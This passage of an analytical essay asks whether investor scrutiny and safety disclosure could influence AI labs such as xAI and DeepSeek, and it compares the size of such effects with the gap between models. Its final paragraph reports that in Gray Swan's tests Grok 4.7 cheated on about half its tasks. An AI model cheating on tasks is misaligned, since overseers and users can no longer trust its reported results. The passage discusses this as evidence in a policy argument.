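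The evidence on attention probably applies to xAI and DeepSeek too, but only if reporters, analysts and inspectors can see the labs' safety records. Neither lab publishes enough about severe risks for that. The Dodd-Frank rule suggests that investors might have some effect on SpaceX if its quarterly reports had to include xAI's dangerous-capability tests. That requirement wouldn't apply to DeepSeek, which is still private.

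Most of these effects are also modest. Caskey and Ozel estimated a gap of about 12% from tens of thousands of records. A gap of that size between shielded and investor-backed AI labs would be impossible to detect among nine companies. In Gray Swan's tests, by comparison, Grok 4.7 cheated on about half its tasks and OpenAI's best model on fewer than one in a hundred. If investors affect safety about as much in AI as in factories and shops, they can explain very little of that difference.
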